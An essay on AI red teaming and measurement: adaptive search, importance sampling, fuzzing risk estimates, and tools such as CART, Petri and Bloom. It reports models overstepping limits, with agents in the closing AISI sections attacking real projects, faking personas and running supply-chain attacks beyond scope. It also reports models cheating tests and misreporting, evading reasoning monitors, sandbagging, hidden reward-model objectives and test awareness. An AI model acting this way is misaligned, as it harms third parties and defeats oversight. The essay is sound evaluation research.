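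Feffer and colleagues also noticed that testers with little time tended to stay with whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, which is a problem if a red team is meant to survey everything that could go wrong. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes such coverage of a system's "harm surface" as the main aim of existing practice, but acknowledges that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. A team can measure its coverage of a list of harms, but not of harms missing from the list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* proposes a broader aim, defining red teaming as critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits the problem, which goes well beyond sending prompts to a model.

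Advisers to governments have mostly stressed the limits of red teaming. CSET writes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there are none, and calls the results a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. It adds that researchers have questioned whether the results are reproducible, because they depend on who is on the team, what instructions the team receives, how many rounds it plays and what tools the model can use.

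The warning is right, but it also applies to benchmarks, because no finite number of refusals proves that a model will never fail. A benchmark that finds no failures at least puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the test, whereas most red-team reports that find no failures give no such number. This is a fault in how companies run and report red teaming, and positive controls could partly correct it.

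### Red teams that confirm and benchmarks that surprise

Suppose a company has retrained its chatbot and claims the chatbot no longer alters dosages. The company gives a red team several versions of the chatbot, some sound and some with the old flaw, without revealing which is which. The red team finds the flaw in nearly all the flawed versions and reports it in hardly any of the sound ones. Two separate teams with similar records then search the retrained chatbot and find nothing. The company stated its claim before the search, and the search would probably have exposed the flaw if it were still there, so the claim has passed a severe test even though nobody wrote the prompts in advance. The result covers only this flaw, or others equally easy to find.

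A benchmark can surprise its users because it fixes the prompts and the scoring but not the replies. Gaikwad originally included 25 HarmBench requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. The model supplied lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A reader of the scores might have concluded that it respected copyright better in Yoruba. Gaikwad dropped these requests from the results because they measured ability instead of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues mention another case, in which researchers noticed that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

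In both cases the fixed test helped, much as Kuhn says precise predictions help scientists notice anomalies. Gaikwad could tell that the Yoruba results were odd because the same requests had produced lyrics in English. But somebody had to read what the model had written to find the reason, because a table of passes and failures would not have revealed it.

A benchmark can't reveal unexpected failures in situations it leaves out. Gaikwad compares AI testing with bank security around 1990, when academic cryptographers judged systems by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedure. Better tests of the mathematics would not have found these weaknesses. Gaikwad therefore wants benchmark publishers to state which languages, legal systems and uses they left out. Gaikwad also proposes scoring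 testers separately on how efficiently they search a given list of harms and how quickly they find harms that should be added to it.

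## Can one automated search both find failures and measure how common they are?

An automated red team can send thousands of prompts, change its approach after each reply and keep a complete record. Testers get a collection of failures and a failure rate from the same run. The failures are evidence of what can go wrong, but the rate depends on which prompts the search tried. To correct the rate, testers need to know how the search chose its prompts and how often each situation arises in actual use.

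### How CART chooses its next test

In CART, the Microsoft Research system, a Challenger writes probes for a Target and a Judge scores the responses. Any language model can take any of the three roles, and the Target can also be an agent working with mock tools. After each round, the system saves the probe, the response and the score in memory. It gives the Challenger extracts from this memory for writing the next probe. The Challenger has to vary something, such as the language or the setting, so that it doesn't keep repeating a prompt that worked.

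The system also uses the memory to choose a risk category for each probe. It begins by trying every category once. After that it relies mainly on Thompson sampling, a rule for dividing a limited number of trials among options whose success rates nobody knows. For a category with f failures in n tests, the computer draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

which represents the failure rates that are plausible after those results. The category with the highest draw gets the next test.

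Suppose one category has produced five failures in ten tests, and another has passed its only test. The second category will still get the next test about 27% of the time, because a single pass is weak evidence that its failures are rare. If it had passed all of twenty tests, it would get the next test only about once in 2,000 times. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) had already used this rule to choose how to alter inputs when testing ordinary software.

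Zhang and colleagues describe a run of 99 rounds over 12 categories. The first 12 rounds, one per category, produced no failures. The first non-zero risk score came in round 13, and from then on the system sent 58 of its 87 probes to the two weakest categories. That left 29 probes for the other ten, so each was tested about four times on average, including the opening round. If the Target passed all four tests in a category, its failure rate there could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

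### One model, many failure rates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adaptation helps by comparing CART with a baseline that sends stored prompts unchanged. CART found a higher failure rate for every Target that had a baseline. On a collection of 760 standard cases, for example, the rate for the model GLM-5.2 was 15 percentage points higher. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar advantage for another adaptive search in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in one open model, while human experts with the same number of queries found 12.

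The comparison shows that the whole system finds more failures than fixed prompts do, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from learning. CART both chooses categories by their results and rewrites prompts, so a Challenger that rewrote prompts in randomly chosen categories might have done nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate each component's contribution, and they give no confidence intervals.

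Another experiment used one Target, Kimi K2.6, with all 49 pairings of seven Challengers and seven Judges. The table shows three of the Challengers and the fixed prompts.

| Source of the probes | Lowest rate with any Judge | Highest rate with any Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.3% | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8.1% | 22.0% | 12.7% |
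| Fixed prompts | 0% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

All these rates describe the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute about 74% of the variation among the 49 pairings to the Challenger and about 6% to the Judge. The rest comes from particular pairings or from chance, and they could not separate the two because they ran each pairing only once. This variation supports their warning that CART's rates do not measure how often failures occur in deployment.

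Running the search for longer doesn't solve the problem. With GPT-5.5 as the Challenger, the average failure rate across the seven Judges was 57.7% after 225 cases and 57.8% after 285, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the estimate is stable. But the rates for individual Judges levelled off at very different values, from 27.7% to 77.0%. A steady rate suggests that the search has settled on a mix of tests, which may be very different from the mix of requests users make.

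### Two situations

Suppose people use a chatbot in two kinds of situation. Situation A accounts for 99% of use, and the chatbot fails there 0.01% of the time. Situation B accounts for the other 1%, and the chatbot fails there 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.06%.

An adaptive search detects that B is weak and runs 900 of its 1,000 tests there. It finds about 45 failures in B and probably none in A. Its raw failure rate is 4.5%, or 75 times the true rate.

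A tester who knows how common each situation is can correct for the search's bias towards B by weighting the failure rates. The failure rate in B was 45 out of 900, or 5%, and B is 1% of use, so B contributes 0.05%. A contributes nothing, because the search found no failures there. The weighted estimate of 0.05% is close to the truth, but the tester has little reason to trust it, because the search ran only 100 tests in A. Those tests could all pass even if A's failure rate were as high as 3%, which would make the overall rate about 3% too.

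A tester who ran a thousand tests drawn from ordinary use would see no failures about 55% of the time. The tester would then know that the overall failure rate was probably below 0.3%, which is a tenth of the limit from the search, but would not know that B was a problem.

There are useful compromises between these two designs:

| Tests in A | Tests in B | Failures expected | Upper limit on A's failure rate if A is clean |
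|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 45 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 500 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 820 | 180 | 9 | 0.36% |
| 990 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.30% |

A statistician who already knew the failure rates and wanted the most precise estimate of the overall rate would choose roughly the third row. That choice still finds about nine failures in B, and would miss B's weakness entirely only about once in 10,000 times. A tester who mainly wants to know that B is weak gains little from the 36 extra failures in the first row.

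One search can therefore do both jobs fairly well in this example, provided it stops pursuing B once the weakness is clear. Thompson sampling instead sends more tests to B as failures accumulate there, which suits a team that wants as many different failures as possible, perhaps to train the next version of the chatbot.

### Importance sampling

The correction in this example is a simple case of importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average from a sample that deliberately favours some cases. Let p(x) be the probability that situation x arises in use, and f(x) the probability that the system fails in it. The overall failure rate is

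P = Σ p(x) f(x),

where the sum covers every situation. The search instead chooses situation x with probability q(x). If yᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 when it passes, the estimate from n tests is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x), so it counts for more when the search was less likely to test x. On average, one test contributes Σ q(x) × f(x) × p(x)/q(x). The q(x) terms cancel, leaving Σ f(x) × p(x), which is P.

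The terms cancel only if q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail in use. Suppose the search cannot reach a third situation, which makes up 0.5% of use and in which the chatbot fails 40% of the time. That situation adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than three times as much as A and B together. The weighted estimate would omit these failures, and the tester could not tell from the results that they were missing.

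The tester must also know p(x) and q(x). The selection probabilities may change after every result, as long as the computer records them before running each test. E-values also let the tester choose each test based on earlier results.

An estimate can be right on average over many searches and still be wrong in almost every one. If each test goes to B with probability 0.9, a failure in B has a weight of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, while a failure in A has a weight of 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. About 99 searches in 100 find no failure in A and give an estimate near 0.05%. In the other search, a single failure in A raises the estimate to about 1%. The average over many searches is the true 0.06%, but a tester normally runs only one.

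CART meets some of these conditions. Thompson sampling picks each category on the list with a probability that can be computed and is never zero. But a category such as "hallucination" covers countless prompts, and the Challenger writes one meant to cause a failure. Nobody knows how likely users are to write that prompt or an equivalent one. Weighting the categories by their share of use would correct for CART's choice of category, but not for the Challenger's choice of prompt.

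### Testing aircraft and cars

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods that don't require knowing how a system works inside. The tester supplies disturbances, such as another aircraft's movements, and checks whether the system breaks a stated rule. One rule in the survey is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

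The survey describes three tasks. Falsification means finding any disturbance that makes the system break the rule. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest probability in the real environment. Failure probability estimation means estimating how likely the system is to break the rule at all. Suppose a car could hit a pedestrian who runs across a motorway or, much more probably, one who steps out from behind a van. Finding either collision would complete the first task. Only the collision by the van could be the most likely failure, and an estimate of the failure probability has to include both, along with every other collision.

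Finding failures and estimating their probability suit different algorithms. To find failures, a program can measure how close each simulation came to failure, for example by the smallest distance between two aircraft, and keep changing the disturbances to bring it closer. This doesn't require knowing how probable the disturbances are. To estimate the probability of failure when failures are rare, Corso and colleagues turn to importance sampling, which needs a probability model of the environment, built from data or expert knowledge.

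*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that one method can find failures, identify the most probable ones, and estimate the probability of failure if it concentrates on the estimate, because it has to find failures along the way and can then pick out the most probable. The argument is sound, but a search designed to find failures may reveal very little about how common they are. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe, without exploring the others.

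The combined method still needs a probability model of the environment. For a chatbot, past conversations could supply one for ordinary users, but they would be a poor guide to attackers, who change their prompts when they learn what works.

### Estimating the chance of something new

All these methods measure failures that somebody has already defined. Software testers can also estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something they have not seen before. They do this in fuzzing, where a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to a piece of software and checks for crashes.

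Böhme (2018) argues in *STADS* that when a fuzzer runs without causing a crash, the tester can claim some degree of confidence that the software has no vulnerabilities. He cites and disputes Hamlet and Taylor's argument that the tester can't claim any, however long the fuzzer runs. He borrows his answer from ecologists, who can't catch every insect in a rainforest but can estimate how many species they have missed. In his analogy, each input is an insect, and what the software does with it, such as the path it takes through the code, is the species.

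The simplest of these estimates comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, whose wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If each input belongs to one species, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input belongs to a new one is

(number of species seen exactly once) / (number of inputs).

Suppose an ecologist has caught 1,000 insects, and 20 of the species appear only once. The estimated chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is 20/1,000, or 2%. This is because if we set aside one of the 1,000 insects at random, there is a 2% chance that its species doesn't appear among the other 999. If the insects are independent draws from the same forest, the next one should belong to a new species about as often.

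A previously unseen crash is one kind of new behavior, so the chance that the next input causes one can't exceed the chance that it produces new behavior. Testers can therefore use the estimated chance of new behavior as an approximate upper limit on the remaining risk, provided they can detect the crash. The limit applies to the fuzzer's next input and may not hold for customers, who may use the software quite differently.

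A chatbot tester could apply the same formula to transcripts drawn at random from real use. If 1,000 transcripts contained six kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance of a new kind in the next transcript would be about 0.6%. A computer can record which path an input takes through a program, but somebody has to decide whether two strange replies are failures of the same kind. With finer categories, more kinds would appear exactly once, and the estimate would rise.

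### What feedback does to the estimate

Most modern fuzzers are adaptive. When an input reaches a new part of the code, a greybox fuzzer saves it and tries variations on it. Suppose an input has to pass two checks to cause a crash, and one random input in 10,000 passes each. A fuzzer without feedback would cause the crash about once in 100 million inputs. A greybox fuzzer saves the first input that passes the first check. If all variations on that input also pass the first check, each has about a one in 10,000 chance of causing the crash. This increase can't be predicted from the inputs tried before the saved one.

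In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for fuzzing without feedback substantially underestimate the risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety. Böhme had been more optimistic in 2018, when he tested an adaptive fuzzer on six programs and found that the estimation errors were reasonably small and shrank as the fuzzer ran.

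*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses a second difficulty, that one input usually runs through many blocks of code. In the paper's example, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run through at least one block seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

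They tested this estimator on eight programs. Without feedback, its average error for the software library Libxml2 was 11% of the true value. With feedback, they combined it with a method designed for adaptive fuzzing, and the average error for Libxml2 rose to nearly 17 times the true value. Across all eight programs, the adapted estimator was typically about 30 times too high. An older alternative was too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program.

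The new estimator is the safer of the two because overestimates waste the tester's time, while underestimates create false confidence. But feedback makes the chance of finding something new much harder to estimate, even in fuzzing, where a computer can run thousands of tests a second and classify the results automatically. CART's first 12 rounds would have been a similarly poor guide to what the next 87 would find.

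### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the adaptive search with a random sample. They ask how a tester with 1,000 queries can predict what will happen when users send 100,000. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that sending it once produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and would look safe in most tests.

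Small probabilities can add up. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. In other cases, most of the danger comes from a few unusually effective queries, and a larger sample will contain more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a pattern. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

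−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants. They estimate these from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample and then extend the curve to larger values of n.

For example, suppose −log Q(n) halves each time n grows tenfold:

| Queries, n | −log Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries would have found no query with much more than a 2% chance of success. But the curve predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed more than a third of the time.

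To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of just the ten highest, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

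For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 or more replies to each query and looked for a key term. The forecasts in that test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they were right about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

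The forecasts can also guide a search. Suppose a red team can afford many queries from a cheap model or a few from an expensive one. In 223 such comparisons, choosing by forecast identified the option whose worst query was more effective 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

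The method assumes that the sample and the later queries come from the same source. A tester could not apply it to the ten best prompts from CART, because they would not be the ten highest in a random sample of known size. Jones and colleagues also did not test what happens when attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, while companies handle billions of queries a day. The researchers expect the curve to extend that far, but nobody has checked whether it does.

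They also explain why they did not just search for the worst prompts. Such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and it can miss common ones that occur on prompts it doesn't try.

Later work has tried to use the search for failures to estimate their probability as well. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting. The computer starts with many random cases and scores how close each is to failure. It keeps the closest, say the top tenth, then copies them and varies the copies at random while keeping them at least that close. It repeats this until it reaches failure, and multiplies together the shares kept at each step to estimate the probability. If six steps each keep a tenth of the cases, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

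So far, Parulekar and Liu have tried this only on tiny language models with one, two or four layers. These models produce text in units called tokens, and a "failure" here means producing one particular next token. They compared the method with existing ones, including importance sampling on the models' inputs. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so its estimate was zero.

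Their own method avoids many of these zeros by varying the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) rather than the prompt. The method has to approximate how those activations vary in normal use, and any error in that approximation carries over into the estimate. It also produces a set of activations instead of a prompt, so a tester would get a probability but no prompt that reproduces the failure.

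## How do testers turn a discovered failure into a measured one?

Most companies that want both discovery and measurement do them in sequence, and a mistake at any step can spoil the later ones. Suppose a company's open search finds one transcript in which its chatbot, while summarising a patient's file, changed a dose from 20 mg to 10 mg without saying so. The company wants to know how often this happens, fix it, and check that the fix worked.

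### Searching with the records kept

In Petri, Anthropic's tool for exploration, a researcher writes seed instructions that each describe a scenario. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the model under test, and judge models score the conversation on qualities such as deception and flattery. In the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seeds. Each of two auditors ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored every transcript.

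Human readers see the transcripts that the judges score as most worrying, so they are unlikely to read one containing a failure the judges miss. A tidy medical summary with one wrong dose may score low on deception and flattery, because nobody instructed the judges to compare doses. The problem is worse in a system like CART, which also uses the scores to choose the next probe, because the search will move away from a failure the judge doesn't detect. Testers can check for this by reading a random sample of low-scoring transcripts. If 2% of low-scoring transcripts contain an altered dose, a random sample of 150 will include at least one about 95% of the time, though the reader still has to notice it.

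Testers should also keep the dull transcripts, since they may later want to search them for a failure nobody had thought of when the tests were run. Anthropic did this after learning that Claude models had reached the open internet in four cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. It scanned its stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

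The scan found all four known incidents, which shows that it can work, but a scan that catches only 40% of such incidents could also have found all four. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so incidents in a different kind of test might be harder to spot.

### Writing the failure down

One transcript suggests many hypotheses. The chatbot may lower doses it considers too high, miscopy numbers in long files, or confuse two drugs with similar names. Before measuring anything, the tester has to decide what to count and where.

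| | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Mishandles medical information | Gives a different dose from the file without saying so |
| Target population | Medical use | Clinicians' requests to summarise a file that contains at least one dose |
| Judge | A model asked whether the summary is safe | A program that compares the doses, with a pharmacist checking each mismatch |
| Threshold | Rarely | Fewer than one summary in 1,000 |

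With this threshold, the tester needs 2,995 summaries without an altered dose to support the claim at 95% confidence.

The judge should compare the two texts rather than rely on the chatbot's own account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model may appear to solve a task when it has instead exploited the test. It reports that every model it checked attempted to cheat and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

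Even a precise definition can leave out something important. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. They found that disciplinary background influences whether people see red teaming as exploration or as classification, and that their ideas of risk often overlook who is using the system and in what context. They also stress that harm can arise over several exchanges. For example, a test with one request per file would miss a chatbot that copies a dose correctly into its first summary but changes it when the doctor asks for a shorter one.

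The definition is too vague if two people who apply it separately to the same 50 transcripts often disagree. Users of Bloom, Anthropic's measurement tool, similarly generate a few sample conversations, check whether these capture the intended behaviour, and adjust the settings. These samples are part of the exploration, so they should not count towards the final rate.

### Freezing the test

Once the definition works, the tester should record it with a date, as in preregistration, along with everything else that could change the result. For Bloom, that includes the description of the behaviour and the agents and judge model that run the test. One agent interprets the description, another invents scenarios, and a third conducts the conversations, playing the user and making up any tool results. The judge model then scores the conversations.

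Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of model for these roles can greatly affect the results. In one experiment, they instructed a model to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the instructed model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale. With other models in that role, the gap was about six points. If a company changes the model in this role between two tests, the reported rate can fall even though the chatbot has not changed.

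Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to rank four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when judging between options. They repeated the ranking under different settings and measured the agreement on a scale where 1 means the order never changed. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed. The researchers therefore recommend that anyone who quotes a Bloom result also publish the full configuration behind it.

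Bloom's configuration sets it to end each conversation when the behaviour appears or after a maximum number of turns. Its rate is therefore the share of conversations in which an agent trying to provoke the behaviour succeeded within that limit. This can be far higher than the rate in ordinary use.

### Finding fresh cases

The tester now needs new cases in place of the transcript that revealed the altered dose. A generator can produce hundreds in an afternoon, but many may be near copies of one another. At one of Bloom's settings, for example, 50 conversations are made up of ten scenarios plus four variations on each.

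The new cases may also resemble the discovery too closely. Bloom accepts example transcripts as a guide, and Gupta and colleagues found that adding a single example raised the measured rate of self-preference. Without one, Bloom tended to invent a different but equally valid kind of scenario. A tester who supplies the altered-dose transcript will probably get many files like it, so it would help to run the test without the example too. If the rate were 12% with the example and 1% without, the tester would know that the failure is concentrated in files like the first, and that neither figure gives the rate for hospitals in general.

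Bloom may not be the best tool for this failure. Gupta and colleagues consider it suitable for subjective behaviours such as flattery, but less so for checking whether an answer is objectively correct. A dose either matches the patient's file or doesn't, so using a simple program to check doses against 3,000 ordinary patient files would give a more useful rate.

### Checking the measurement

Before trusting the rate, the tester needs to know that the test can detect the failure. Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom with ten models, each instructed to show a particular quirk, such as flattery or defending the interests of inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions. The judge could not see the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks.

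The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary comparison model, which was supposed to lack this quirk, promoted itself about as much as the instructed one, so Bloom had not missed a difference between them.

These positive controls were fairly easy, because the models had explicit instructions to misbehave and Bloom had a description of what to look for. A company could build harder controls for the altered doses by making versions of the chatbot that change one dose in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000. In a test of 3,000 summaries with one dose each, the one-in-100 version should produce about 30 altered doses, and the number should nearly always fall between 19 and 41. If the test finds only five, the judge is missing most of them.

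### Does the search discover anything?

Testers can reveal the flaw beforehand when they are testing a measuring tool, but they have to hide it from the people searching when they are testing a search. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to look for anything worrying and explain it. The teams knew neither the aim nor how the model had been trained.

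The hidden aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model invented documents describing 52 flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just 47 habits.

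Three of the four teams identified the aim within the three days allowed. Their methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity, and provoking it in conversation. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

The successes are convincing because the aim was so specific that a team that reports something wrong with every model would have been very unlikely to name it by luck. But three successes in four give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 19% to 99%. With one model and only one team on restricted access, the exercise also can't show how much the access mattered. The teams also had reason to expect something to find. Including some sound models would show how often a team reports a hidden aim that isn't there.

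Researchers can also use such exercises to compare methods. AISI has run one to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. The published results for Petri 2.0 show how realistic its scenarios are and how models compare, but not how often Petri finds a planted flaw that its users don't know about. Bloom's results are evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour somebody has described, but they aren't evidence that Petri can discover one.

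### Repair and retest

Suppose the test finds that the chatbot alters doses in 5% of summaries, and the developers retrain it using the failures they have collected, which all happen to involve doses in milligrams. The table gives invented results for three repairs.

| | Found cases altered | New cases in milligrams altered | New cases in other units altered | Summaries that omit the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
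| Before the repair | 100% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Sound repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Narrow repair | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Evasive repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

All three repairs pass every case the tester has already found. Only new cases that differ from those used in training can expose the narrow repair, so the tester should set some aside before the repair begins, which is another use of data splitting. The evasive repair passes these too, because a summary with no dose can't contain a wrong one. The tester can catch it only by counting something other than the original failure.

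The withheld cases are useful only until the developers see them. If the developers read the ones that failed and train the chatbot on them, those become found cases too, and the tester must replace them.

Even with new cases every time, a company can retest a chatbot until it passes. A chatbot that still alters one dose in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 summaries without an error. If the company tries ten repairs and none helps, the chance that at least one test finds no errors is about 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, the company would have to plan for ten attempts and require 5,296 error-free summaries each time.

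### When the model knows the test

A published test can get into a model's training data, and the model may then do well on those cases without having improved on others. Testers can check for this by writing new cases to the same specification and comparing the results. If the chatbot alters doses in 0.1% of the published files and 3% of the new ones, the published files are no longer a reliable measure of how often it alters doses. Bloom's fresh scenarios offer some protection, but Gupta and colleagues warn that models may learn to recognise its tests if the conversations end up in future training data.

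Models can also recognise a test they have never seen, from clues such as an implausible user or an obvious temptation to misbehave. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds with more concrete detail and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and triggers a rewrite if one looks unrealistic. The rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 37.2% with the classifier alone. If a model had shown awareness in 40% of conversations, a 47.3% drop would bring that to about 21%.

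Anthropic developed these remedies by checking whether models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. It expects the remedies also reduced unspoken suspicion, but has no firm evidence of how much. Counting such remarks may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI found that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when researchers instructed them to.

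The remedies also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought it more likely that some models had missed the temptations, which now came later and among more ordinary material, than that their behaviour had improved. A test can therefore lose sensitivity as it becomes more realistic. Running the old and new versions on a model known to act on the temptations would show how much sensitivity the test had lost.

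Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic released Petri 3.0 in May 2026 and passed its development to an independent nonprofit. An add-on called Dish can run tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in actual use. Anthropic has also integrated Bloom with Petri, so a researcher can explore and measure with connected tools. The two tasks still need different settings, and the researcher has to decide when to stop exploring.

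### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 AISI was running a planned comparison of two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models on them, 122 runs in all, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. On 28 July its security team unexpectedly noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

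AISI staff went back through the transcripts and found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations (*Incident Report*, August 2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

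Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but that figure averages over very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed, and AISI thinks this may have contributed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. The runs do show that the behaviour is possible, and the records are detailed enough for somebody to write a test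 for it.

### A rate of 29.2%

In September AISI published a test of one such behaviour, attacking software outside the scope of the task by inserting malicious code into that software's supply chain. This time the internet was simulated, and the safeguards against hacking were again switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

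AISI also varied the instructions. Even when it stated that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear instructions therefore can't fully explain Astra's behaviour, though they may have contributed to what other models did in July.

The 29.2% applies to a narrow set of situations. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may make it more likely to take an unauthorised route than it would be at the start of a task. According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed the simulation. A model might behave better if it thinks somebody is watching, or attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the rate could be biased in either direction.

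GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets of results, but its rates are not comparable. The July rate of one run in 35 includes any unsanctioned action on the real internet, while the September rate of 6.3% includes only completed attacks in a simulation.

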